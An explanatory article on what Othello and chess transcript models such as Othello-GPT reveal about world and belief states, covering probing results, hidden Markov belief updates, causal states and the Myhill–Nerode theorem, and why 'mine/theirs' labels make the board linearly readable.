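# What Othello and chess transcript models show about world states and belief states

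## The games, the models and the question

A game transcript model is a neural network that learns a board game from written records. Its input is a transcript, the list of moves in one game, coded as a sequence of tokens (the units a language model takes in). The network is not given the board or the rules, and it is trained only to predict the next token. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the best-known of these networks, Othello-GPT, and found that they could recover the positions of the discs from the numbers it computes internally.

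Interest in such small models comes from a dispute about large ones. On the deflationary view, a language model gets good at prediction by matching surface statistics, such as how often "dog" rather than "cat" follows "The best pet is a". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes this view and rejects it. The rival view is that good enough prediction requires some model of whatever the text is about. The dispute is hard to settle with ordinary text because nobody can write down the exact state of the world behind a page of prose, whereas anybody can write down the exact state of a board game. This is probably why the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) still finds the internal evidence for world models strongest in limited domains such as game boards.

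Work on chess came before work on Othello. In 2020 Presser and Branwen, and separately Noever and colleagues, trained language models on chess moves, mainly to see how well the models played. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) tested whether such a model keeps track of the pieces. They wrote each move as a starting square and an ending square (e2e4) and trained a GPT-2 architecture from scratch on up to 200,000 games. This notation let them give the model a game followed by only the starting square of a next move, and check the ending square it predicted. If a bishop stands on f1, for example, the token after f1 should be a square that this bishop can reach. If the model outputs g1, it has probably lost track of which piece is on f1, since no bishop moves that way. On 1,000 test positions, each more than 50 moves into a game,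 the model trained on the most games gave a legal ending square 97.7% of the time when prompted with the piece that the player actually moved next.

That is evidence about the model's outputs. Li and colleagues wanted to study the internal representation, so they used Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but still has far too many possible games for a model to memorise.

### Othello as a list of words

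Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, two players share an 8×8 board and a supply of discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre, two of each colour, and Black moves first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square and outflanks at least one opposing disc, which means that an unbroken straight line of opposing discs lies between the new disc and another of the mover's colour. The mover then flips all the outflanked discs, in every direction. A player must move if a legal move exists and pass otherwise. The game ends when neither player can move, which can happen before the board is full, and the colour with more discs showing wins.

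Li and colleagues name each square by a letter for its row and a number for its column, and count the squares in reading order. They skip the four centre squares, which hold discs from the start and so never receive a new one. This gives a vocabulary of 60 words, in which A4 is word 4 and H6 is word 58.

A short opening shows how much this notation leaves out. Black starts on D4 and E5, White on D5 and E4 (the mirror image of the official set-up, which makes no difference to play). Suppose Black plays C5, White replies C6, and Black continues with D6. The network receives the words 21, 22, 28 and nothing else. On the board, meanwhile:

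1. Black's disc on C5 traps the white disc on D5 against E5, and D5 turns black.
2. White's disc on C6 traps the same disc diagonally against E4, and D5 turns white again.
3. Black's disc on D6 traps it along the row against D4, and D5 turns black.

So one disc has changed colour three times in three moves, and the vocabulary has no word for its square. It is easy to tell from a transcript whether a square is occupied, since a square is occupied if its word has appeared or if it is in the centre. Colour is harder to determine. The transcript doesn't mark colour and has no word for a pass, so no token shows when one player moves twice in a row.

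### Training, layers and the residual stream

At each point in a game Othello-GPT outputs a probability for each of the 60 words. Training compares this output with the move that actually came next and adjusts the network's weights, by gradient descent, to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_0,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $y_t$ is the move at step $t$. A model that gives high probability to the moves that occur has a low loss. Nothing in the formula mentions discs, colours or legality.

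Li and colleagues trained two models of the same design on different collections of games. The synthetic model learned from 20 million games of legal but otherwise random moves. The championship model learned from four fifths of a set of about 140,000 games between human tournament players. Random games contain no strategy, so the best possible predictor for them spreads its probability over only the legal moves. The synthetic model comes close to that standard. On games outside its training set, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network.

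To test whether the synthetic model had simply memorised its games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games from which they had removed every game opening with C5, a quarter of the whole game tree. Its error rate on the sequences missing from its training data was still only 0.02%. Some of the test *positions* may have occurred in training, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board. But the network receives only moves, so memorised sequences can't explain the result.

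Othello-GPT is a transformer, the same kind of network as today's large language models, though a tiny one. It first turns each token into a vector of 512 numbers, the embedding, and then passes this vector through eight layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and the part called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) does further computation within a single position. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something and adds it on, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes, then

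$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

Strictly, the attention part of $F_\ell$ also draws on the streams of earlier positions. After the last layer, one more linear map turns the stream into 60 scores, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. Attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so the stream at move 20 depends only on the first 20 moves. If the network has a copy of the board after move 20, that stream is the natural place to look for it.

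### Probes

Researchers usually look inside a network with a probe, a separate classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from the network's activations (the numbers it computes while running). For Othello, they run many games through the trained network and record the residual stream after some layer. They use an ordinary Othello program to work out whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or nothing at each of those moments. Then they train the probe to predict a square's contents from the recorded vector, and score it on examples held back from training. Othello-GPT itself does not change.

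Li and colleagues used two kinds. A linear probe applies a single matrix of weights to the stream $x$:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx).$$

With 512 inputs and three possible answers, that is about 1,500 weights per square. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network of its own,

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x)\big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

The choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe affects what a successful result shows. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the network's activations, so when it works, the fact was already there in a simple form. The network's later layers could also use that form easily, since, as Elhage and colleagues point out, layers take their input from the residual stream through linear maps. A nonlinear probe can do some computing of its own, so the probe may have worked out the answer rather than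 the network. Toshniwal and colleagues had raised this worry about probes in general, and it was one of their reasons for testing their chess model with prompts.

### Hidden states and belief states

The Othello board state is a special case of the hidden state in a hidden Markov model, a more general framework that lets us ask precisely what information a predictor needs. A hidden Markov model is a process that is always in one of a set of states that an observer cannot see. At each step it emits a token and moves to a next state, with fixed probabilities. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a process with one matrix per token, where the entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. In Othello, the tokens are the moves, and the hidden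 state is the contents of every square plus whose turn it is, which together determine the legal moves.

Now take an ideal observer who knows all the matrices but sees only the tokens. The most this observer can have is a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given the sequence so far. Write it as a row vector $\eta$. When token $x$ arrives, the new belief is the old belief times that token's matrix, divided by the sum of the result:

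$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. The denominator is also the probability that the observer gave to token $x$ before seeing it, so a belief state already contains a prediction of the next token.

Shai and colleagues give a small example, a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and then starts again. It has three states: $S_0$ (about to emit 0), $S_1$ (about to emit 1) and $S_R$ (about to emit the random bit). An observer who joins at an unknown moment starts with one third on each. Suppose the first token is 1. It could have come from $S_1$, which always emits 1 and leads to $S_R$, or from $S_R$, which emits 1 half the time and leads to $S_0$. Multiplying gives $\tfrac16$ on $S_0$, nothing on $S_1$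 and $\tfrac13$ on $S_R$. These add up to $\tfrac12$, so after division the belief is $\tfrac13$, 0 and $\tfrac23$. Applying the same rule to a few more sequences gives:

| Tokens so far | $S_0$ | $S_1$ | $S_R$ | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

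In the last two rows, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, even though the observer is unsure which of two states is the current one after 1, 0 and certain of the state after 0, 1. The difference first shows in the prediction for the token after next. After 0, 1 that token must be 0, while after 1, 0 it may well be 1.

In computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction that grew out of physics, a causal state is a class of histories that all imply the same probabilities for everything that can follow. A predictor has to distinguish these classes to predict the whole future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, also describe how to find them in steps. The first step groups histories by their probabilities for the next token alone, which gives the coarsest grouping. The second splits those groups wherever the probabilities for the next two tokens differ,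 and later steps do the same for the next three tokens and beyond, until considering longer futures produces no more splits. In the example, the histories 1, 0 and 0, 1 share a group at the first step and separate at the second. Othello has a close counterpart to the coarsest grouping, the next-move partition, which groups together all boards that have the same set of legal next moves, however different their discs.

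### What a predictor might hold

Does training on prediction make a network hold the actual state of the world, a probability distribution over possible states, or only what the next token needs? These differ in the three-state process. After the tokens 1, 0, a network that keeps only what the next token needs could store "coin flip" and treat the history exactly like 0, 1. A network that holds a belief state would assign probability 1/2 to each of $S_0$ and $S_1$. No network could reliably hold the actual state, because the tokens don't determine it; it could at best store a guess.

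It isn't obvious in advance which of these a transformer should learn, because the loss only scores the next token. But training scores the next token at every position, so a distinction that is useless now may be needed a few moves later. Shai and colleagues take this as a reason to expect belief states. They are more cautious about transformers than about recurrent networks, because a transformer can always go back to the earlier tokens, while a recurrent network has to carry everything forward in a single running memory.

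In Othello, a network that kept only the next-move partition could predict legal moves perfectly without holding the full board. The other two possibilities, tracking the world and tracking beliefs about it, are harder to tell apart in this game because the moves so far fix the board completely. The ideal observer's belief always gives probability one to a single position, so both kinds of network would hold the same board.

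## Why the move history leaves no doubt about the board

An ideal observer is certain of the Othello board because it knows the starting position, the transcript records every move, and each legal move turns a given board into exactly one next board. Its belief state therefore starts with all its probability on one board, and each update moves all of that probability to the next board. By induction, the observer is certain of the board after every move.

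Write $e_i$ for the point-mass belief in board $i$, a row vector with a 1 in place $i$ and zeros everywhere else. Before the first move, the belief is the point mass on the starting board. Now suppose that after some number of moves the belief is $e_i$, and the next word in the transcript is $x$. Multiplying $e_i$ by the matrix $T^{(x)}$ picks out row $i$ of that matrix, which lists the probability of playing $x$ and arriving at each possible board. The rules of Othello allow only one result, board $j$, so the row has a single nonzero entry $p$, in place $j$. The update rule then gives

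$$\eta' = \frac{e_i\,T^{(x)}}{e_i\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}} = \frac{p\,e_j}{p} = e_j.$$

The new belief is again a point mass, and the same step applies to the next move and every move after that.

The probability $p$ that the player would choose this move cancels, so the observer's belief about the board doesn't depend on how the players choose. The argument therefore covers both random games and tournament games. The same list of moves leads to the same board whether the players are good or bad, even though skill affects what they are likely to play next.

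Travers and Crutchfield (2010), in *Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources*, call the single-successor condition unifilarity and call an observer who is certain of the hidden state synchronised. They note that under unifilarity a synchronised observer stays synchronised, which is the induction step above. Most of their paper is about observers who start out not knowing the state. They prove that if some finite sequence can reveal the state of a unifilar process, the probability that an observer is still unsure after $L$ symbols falls exponentially with $L$. The Othello observer is already synchronised before the first move.

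### A hidden choice of successor

Each of the three conditions is necessary. Unifilarity, for example, would fail in a version of Othello where a hidden coin toss decided after each move whether the outflanked discs flip. An observer could then know the starting position, read every move and still not know the colours of the discs.

One of the small processes in Travers and Crutchfield's paper shows how an observer can become unsure of the state. It has two states, A and B. In A it always emits a 1, then either stays in A or moves to B. In B it either emits a 1 and stays, or emits a 0 and returns to A. If both options in each state are equally likely and the observer knows that the process starts in A, the observer's probability for A is one half after a single 1, one third after two, one quarter after three, and $1/(n+1)$ after $n$ consecutive 1s. A 0 restores certainty, because only B emits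 a 0 and it then always returns to A, but the next 1 makes the observer unsure again.

### Passes

Othello transcripts leave out passes. Under the US Othello Association's *Tournament Rules*, a player with no legal move says "pass" and hits the clock, but the transcript doesn't record the pass. Transcripts therefore seem to fail the condition that they record every move.

It would fail if players could pass whenever they liked. Some squares are legal for both players at once, and when the word for such a square came up, the observer couldn't tell whose disc had gone there. The belief would then split between two boards. But under the rules of the World Othello Federation a player passes only when no legal move exists, and whether one exists depends only on the board. The observer can therefore work out every pass with the following procedure:

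1. Place the new disc and flip the discs that it outflanks.
2. If the opponent now has a legal move, give the turn to the opponent.
3. If the opponent has none but the mover does, let the mover play again.
4. If neither player has a legal move, end the game.

Given a board and a word, these steps produce exactly one new board and at most one player to move. The successor now includes the pass, and the proof needs no changes.

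Passes make the observer's work harder. In a game without them, Black plays every odd-numbered word and White every even-numbered one, so the observer can tell whose turn it is by counting. After one pass the pattern reverses, and an observer who only counted would assign the wrong colour to the next disc. To get it right, the observer has to notice that a player had no legal move, which requires knowing the colours of the discs on the board.

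### A transcript that starts late

Unlike a missing pass, a missing opening move creates doubt about the board. If we delete the first move from the earlier opening C5, C6, D6, an observer who knows that one move is missing sees C6 first.

Black has four possible first moves: C5, D6, E3 and F4. White can answer with C6 only if Black played C5 or D6. In random games these two cases are equally likely, so the belief is half on a board with a black disc on C5 and half on its mirror image, with a black disc on D6. What happens to this doubt depends on Black's next move:

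| Next word | Legal if Black began with C5 | Legal if Black began with D6 | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| C7 or D6 | yes | no | certain |
| B6 or C5 | no | yes | certain |
| E3 or F4 | yes | yes | still half and half |

Seeing E3 or F4 doesn't help the observer tell the two boards apart, because each board has four legal moves and so gives these words the same probability.

As long as unifilarity holds, an observer who is unsure of the starting board never has more boards to consider as the game goes on. Travers and Crutchfield track the set of states an observer still considers possible. Each new symbol either rules a candidate out or sends it to a single successor, so the set never grows. It shrinks when a symbol is impossible for one of the candidates, or when two candidates arrive at the same state. For the machines they study, which run forever, the remaining uncertainty almost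 always disappears in the long run. But a game of Othello lasts at most 60 moves, so an observer who joined late might still be unsure of the board when it ended.

Othello-GPT receives each game from the first move, so its input determines the board exactly. If a network received only a window of recent moves, several boards would usually be consistent with them, and the ideal belief would be a distribution over those boards.

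### A walk on three positions

The same contrast is easier to follow in a process small enough to calculate by hand. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained sequence models on walks along a line of two to five positions. The tokens are L (one step left), stay, and R (one step right). L is illegal at the left end and R at the right end, and each token is drawn uniformly at random from the moves legal at the current position.

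In the experiments with three positions, every walk starts at position 1, so an observer always knows the current position, which is 1 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls. The observer would be equally certain with any other known starting position.

Now suppose the start is unknown, with probability 1/3 on each position, and the first token is L. L isn't legal from position 1. Position 2 has three legal moves, so L occurs there a third of the time and leads to position 1. Position 3 has two legal moves, so L occurs there half the time and leads to position 2. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac19$ for position 1 and $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac16$ for position 2. Dividing by their sum, $\tfrac{5}{18}$, gives the belief $(0.4,\,0.6,\,0)$.

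The prediction for the next move averages over the two remaining positions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{L}) &= 0.6\cdot\tfrac13 = 0.2,\\
P(\text{stay}) &= 0.4\cdot\tfrac12 + 0.6\cdot\tfrac13 = 0.4,\\
P(\text{R}) &= 0.4\cdot\tfrac12 + 0.6\cdot\tfrac13 = 0.4.
\end{aligned}
$$

No single position gives these odds. Position 1 gives 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and position 2 gives one third to each move. If the next token is another L, the walker must have been at position 2 and is now at position 1, so the observer knows the walker's position from then on.

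The table compares this observer with one who knows that the walk began at position 3. Each belief gives the probabilities of positions 1, 2 and 3, in that order, and values in the last column are rounded to two decimals.

| Moves so far | Belief, start known to be 3 | Belief, start unknown | Next L, stay, R, start unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 1) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.28, 0.44, 0.28 |
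| L | (0, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 |
| L, stay | (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.17, 0.42, 0.42 |
| L, L | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.00, 0.50, 0.50 |

In the third row, a stay changes the belief even though the walker doesn't move. Position 1 produces a stay half the time and position 2 only a third of the time, so a stay is mild evidence for position 1. The observer who knew the start learns nothing new about the position from the same token.

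Until the observer is certain of the position, its belief also depends on its starting assumption. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, start an observer from the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the process spends in each state over a long run. For this walk that is $(\tfrac27, \tfrac37, \tfrac27)$, since the middle position is the easiest to reach. A single L then gives $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$ instead of $(0.4,\,0.6,\,0)$. After a second L, both observers are certain of position 1, and their starting assumptions no longer matter.

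### Four levels of detail

The observer of a complete transcript ends up with the whole board. Someone who only wants to predict moves can manage with less. It helps to separate four levels of detail, each of which groups histories more coarsely than the one above it:

| Level | Two histories fall together if |
|---|---|
| History | they are the same list of moves |
| Board state | they lead to the same discs with the same player to move |
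| Causal state | they give the same probability to every possible continuation |
| Next-move partition | they allow the same set of legal next moves |

The order in the table holds for random games, where the probabilities of future moves depend only on the board. In games between people, the history also contains evidence about the players' skill, which is not part of the board state.

Different orders of moves can lead to the same position. In the opening above, the sequence C5, C6, D6 leaves black discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5 and white discs on C6 and E4. The sequence D6, C6, C5 leads to the same position. White moves next in both cases, so nothing that happens later can depend on which sequence was played.

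Boards with different discs belong to the same causal state if their futures are identical. The simplest example is a full board. No move can follow it, so all full boards belong to one causal state, whatever the colours of their discs. They may have different winners, but this doesn't affect the transcript, which has already ended. Boards where the game ends early because neither player can move also belong to this causal state.

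Different boards start to merge into the same causal state before the game ends. If H8 is the only empty square, the transcript can only continue with H8 or stop. H8 follows if either player can take it, after a pass if necessary, and otherwise the game is over. All boards with only H8 empty therefore fall into two causal states, and the colours of the other 63 discs matter only for determining which one.

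A more general case is colour reversal, which turns over every disc on a board and gives the move to the other player. The rules for legality and flipping depend only on which discs belong to the mover and which to the opponent. Colour reversal changes neither set, so the same squares are legal, the same discs flip, and the same passes occur. After any move, the two resulting boards are again colour-reversed copies of each other, so by induction every continuation is legal on both or on neither. A predictor therefore loses nothing by using relative colour coding, which describes each disc as "mine" or "theirs" from the side of the player to move, instead of as black or white.

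Colour reversal merges few boards that occur in transcripts. A board and its colour-reversed copy have discs on the same squares, so both take the same number of moves to reach. Without passes, that number determines whose turn it is, but the two boards have different players to move. Both can therefore occur only if the numbers of passes leading to them differ by an odd number. For games without passes, relative colour coding contains the same information as absolute colour coding.

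Shalizi and Crutchfield prove the general result behind these examples. Causal states predict the future as well as the complete history does, and any other set of states that predicts equally well must be a refinement of them, except in cases of probability zero. Board states are such a refinement. The theorems cover stationary processes, which run forever and have the same statistics at all times. Games aren't stationary because they begin and end, but the definition of a causal state still makes sense for them because it only requires comparing the probabilities of continuations.

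Two boards can allow the same moves now and different moves later. Late in a game, for instance, H8 might be the only legal move on each of two boards, but another move might follow it on only one of them. The five-position walk is a simpler example. Positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow L, stay and R, so the next-move partition puts them in one group. Looking two moves ahead separates them, because L, L is impossible only from position 2 and R, R is impossible only from position 4. All five positions are therefore different causal states. In the three-position walk, each position has a different set of legal moves, so looking one move ahead is enough to tell them apart.

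A model can nearly always predict a legal move without having any information about the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game called cumulative Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A column is a legal move until it fills up, so the state is just the number of discs in each column. In the paper's example, two boards both allow moves in all seven columns. Some sequence of four moves can tell these boards apart, but about $8.8\times10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both. If the columns are 1,000 squares high, a model that ignores the history and gives every column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

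A predictor that was right about the legal moves after *every* history would also be right about every longer continuation, because a continuation is just one next move after another. Vafa, Chen and colleagues prove this too. They object to treating a nearly perfect score as a sign of a nearly complete model of the game.

Another limitation of the next-move partition is that the current group and the next token don't always determine the next group. In the five-position walk, an observer who knows only that the walker is in the middle group, and then sees L, can't tell whether the walker has reached position 1 or is still in the group. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the current causal state and the next token, by contrast, do determine the next causal state. A perfect predictor that works from a running memory therefore has to store at least the causal state, though a transformer could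 in principle recompute the legal moves at each step.

### The Myhill–Nerode theorem

The idea of merging histories with identical futures also has a version without probabilities, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode developed in the 1950s. It belongs to the theory of formal languages, where a language is just a set of sequences. For Othello, let the language be the set of all legal openings of any length, up to complete games. Two sequences $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equivalent if no continuation tells them apart, that is, if for every continuation $z$

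$$s_1z \in \mathcal{L} \iff s_2z \in \mathcal{L}.$$

The theorem connects these classes to deterministic finite automata. These automata have finitely many states, including a reject state for sequences that break the rules, and each state has exactly one successor for each symbol. A language has such an automaton exactly when it has finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest such automaton has one state for each class, and for any two of its states, there is a continuation that it accepts from one and rejects from the other.

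Othello has finitely many boards, so a finite automaton can follow its rules. An automaton with one state for every combination of board and player to move would do so perfectly, but it would be larger than necessary. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) gives a small example of the same redundancy, in which two words lead to different states although any further word has the same outcome after both. Merging such states gives the smallest automaton. Finding which states to merge can take several rounds, as it does for causal states, but *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) gives a limit. In an automaton with $n$ states, if any continuation separates two states, then one of at most $n-2$ symbols does. The five-position walk has six states, including the reject state, so the limit is four moves, though we saw that two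 are enough.

*A Hilbert Space of Stationary Ergodic Processes* (Chattopadhyay, 2018) makes the link to computational mechanics explicit. It treats causal states as the classes of a probabilistic Nerode equivalence, under which two possible histories are equivalent if every continuation has the same probability after both. Myhill and Nerode's relation depends only on which continuations are possible, while this one also depends on how likely they are.

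If every move is drawn uniformly from the legal ones, causal-state equivalence and Myhill-Nerode equivalence sort histories into the same classes. For one direction, suppose two histories are in the same causal state. Every continuation then has the same probability after both, so the same continuations have nonzero probability. Under uniform draws those are exactly the legal continuations, so the histories are also Myhill-Nerode equivalent.

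For the other direction, take two histories that have the same legal continuations, and write $A(h)$ for the set of legal moves after history $h$. The probability of a continuation $z_1 \dots z_k$ is a product with one factor per move:

$$P(z_1\dots z_k \mid h)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|A(h\,z_1\dots z_{i-1})|}.$$

Each factor depends only on the number of legal moves at that point. The two histories have the same legal continuations, so they have the same legal moves at every later point. The corresponding factors are therefore equal, and so are their products, which means the histories belong to the same causal state.

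When players choose their moves, two boards with the same legal continuations can be in different causal states. For example, if Black and White both like to flip as many discs as possible, differences in disc colour could make different moves attractive on the two boards. Two boards with different legal continuations can also be in the same causal state, if no player ever chooses the only continuation that separates them. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, raise a related problem for chess models. They argue that training on the next token in high-quality games gives a model no way to distinguish illegal moves from legal but bad ones. This was one reason why they trained some of their models to match a uniform distribution over the legal moves instead. In the random games of the synthetic Othello model, legality and probability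 coincide, so the Myhill–Nerode classes are exactly what an ideal predictor of the whole future has to distinguish.

### What certainty about the board adds

Boards with identical futures also show how much the observer's certainty depends on knowing the starting position. Suppose an observer joins a game late and two such boards are possible. Every later word has the same probability under both, so the odds between them never change. If the two boards are colour-reversed copies, they also never become the same board, so the observer could watch to the end and still need the opening moves to learn which one was real.

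Travers and Crutchfield exclude this situation by definition, because their theorems cover only unifilar machines in which no two states have the same future. With one state per board, the Othello rules form a unifilar machine, but some of its states have the same future. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data, and they expect a transformer to learn beliefs over the states of a minimal one. A minimal model of random Othello games would represent two boards with identical futures as a single state.

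An ideal observer who has seen every move so far is certain of the whole board, including details that no later move depends on. Predicting the rest of the game requires only the causal state, a coarser description of that board, and predicting the next move requires even less. A network could discard the detail it doesn't need for prediction without increasing its training loss, so we can only learn by experiment how much of the board a trained network keeps.

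## Reading the board with nonlinear and linear probes

Trying to read all 64 squares out of Othello-GPT's residual stream is the most direct way to find out how much of the board it keeps. Li and colleagues did this and found the board, but concluded that the network stores it in a nonlinear form. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, read the same network with linear probes and got almost every square right. They succeeded because they trained the probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player to move, instead of whether it was black.

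### How well the network knows the rules

Each of Othello-GPT's eight layers runs eight attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and the network has about 25 million adjustable weights. The synthetic model's 0.01% rate of illegal moves counts only the most probable move at each step. Two later tests provide more detail.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) ran the released synthetic model on 1,000 new random games. The model's top move was legal in 58,958 of 58,992 positions, or 99.94%. The rate fell to 98.67% just after a pass, where one would expect more errors because the network has to infer passes from the discs.

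In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that the network gives to illegal moves. The total stays low for most of the game but grows with the move number, reaching 7.1% at move 58. An ideal predictor would give illegal moves zero probability, so the network is close to ideal early on and less so near the end, even though its first choice is nearly always legal. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes also make more mistakes about the board near the end of the game.

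### Black, white or empty

Li and colleagues labelled every square black, white or empty, and trained separate probes on the stream after each layer. They used 80% of the recorded examples for training and the rest for testing.

Two simple baselines help in judging the scores. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong on about 53% of squares, the average share occupied over a game. Li and colleagues note that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, so even a linear probe should get occupancy right. If it then guessed the colour of each disc at random, it would be wrong on half the occupied squares, or about 26% of the board.

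These are the error rates in per cent:

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
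| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

On an untrained network, both kinds of probe do about as well as the coin-toss strategy. Linear probes do only slightly better on trained networks, where their lowest error rate is 20.4%, or about 13 wrong squares per board.

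Nonlinear probes do far better than linear ones. On the synthetic model, their error falls to 1.7% after layer 7, which is about one wrong square per board. The same kind of probe has a much higher error on an untrained network, so training must have made the board much easier to recover from the residual stream. Chance in probe training can't explain these gaps, because the standard deviations over 100 runs with different random seeds were at most 0.1 percentage points.

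The error on the synthetic model falls with every layer up to the seventh, which suggests that the network computes the board gradually. It then rises to 4.6% after layer 8, perhaps because the last layer only has to supply the scores for the next move. Accuracy also depends on how long a square has been in its current state. With moderately sized nonlinear probes, Li and colleagues got their best results on squares that had changed neither very recently nor very long ago. They take this to mean that the network needs time to encode a change and later starts to lose the information.

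The board is much harder to read from the championship model than from the model trained on random games. The best probe gets 9.4% of squares wrong, about six per board. The championship model was trained on strategic play, but also on less than a hundredth as many games, so the comparison can't separate the effect of strategic play from the effect of having fewer games.

Li and colleagues concluded from the contrast between the linear and nonlinear columns that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". A nonlinear representation would be an awkward way to store the board, since later layers read the residual stream through linear maps and would first have to decode the colour of a disc.

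### Mine, theirs or empty

Nanda and colleagues used the synthetic model's weights, which Li and colleagues had released. They labelled each disc "mine" or "theirs", depending on whose turn it was, instead of black or white. They tested the probes on 1,000 games held back from training.

With the old labels, their linear probes got about 75% of squares right at nearly every layer, and nonlinear probes reached 98.7%. With the new labels, a linear probe got 90.9% of squares right at the shallowest layer and 99.6% at the best one. That is one wrong square in every four boards, and it is more accurate than the more powerful nonlinear probes were with the old labels.

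Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same split in an eight-layer network that they trained themselves on random games. Both rows below are for linear probes on that network, with accuracies converted to error rates in per cent so that they compare directly with the table above:

| Labels | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
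| Black, white, empty | 24.3 | 24.2 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.4 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 9.2 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first row hardly changes with depth, while the second improves steadily until layer 6. Anyone who looked only at the first row would conclude that layers 2 to 8 contribute nothing to the model's representation of the board.

### A product of two signs

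Changing the labels matters so much because absolute colour is the product of relative colour and whose turn it is. Take one disc, and write $r=+1$ if it is mine and $r=-1$ if it is theirs. Write $s=+1$ if Black is to move and $s=-1$ if White is. If $c=+1$ stands for a black disc and $c=-1$ for a white one, then

$$c = r\,s.$$

Suppose the residual stream holds $r$ and $s$ in linear form, each along its own direction. From these two numbers, a linear probe can compute only a score of the form

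$$f = \alpha r + \beta s + \delta,$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ are constants that training can adjust. To read absolute colour correctly, $f$ must be positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. There are four cases:

| Disc | To move | $r$ | $s$ | Score $f$ | Required sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | Black | $+1$ | $+1$ | $\alpha+\beta+\delta$ | positive |
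| black | White | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-\alpha-\beta+\delta$ | positive |
| white | Black | $-1$ | $+1$ | $-\alpha+\beta+\delta$ | negative |
| white | White | $+1$ | $-1$ | $\alpha-\beta+\delta$ | negative |

The two scores for black discs add up to $2\delta$, and so do the two scores for white discs. The black scores must be positive and the white scores negative, so $\delta$ would have to be both positive and negative, which no choice of constants allows. This is the XOR problem, the standard example of a function that a linear classifier cannot learn.

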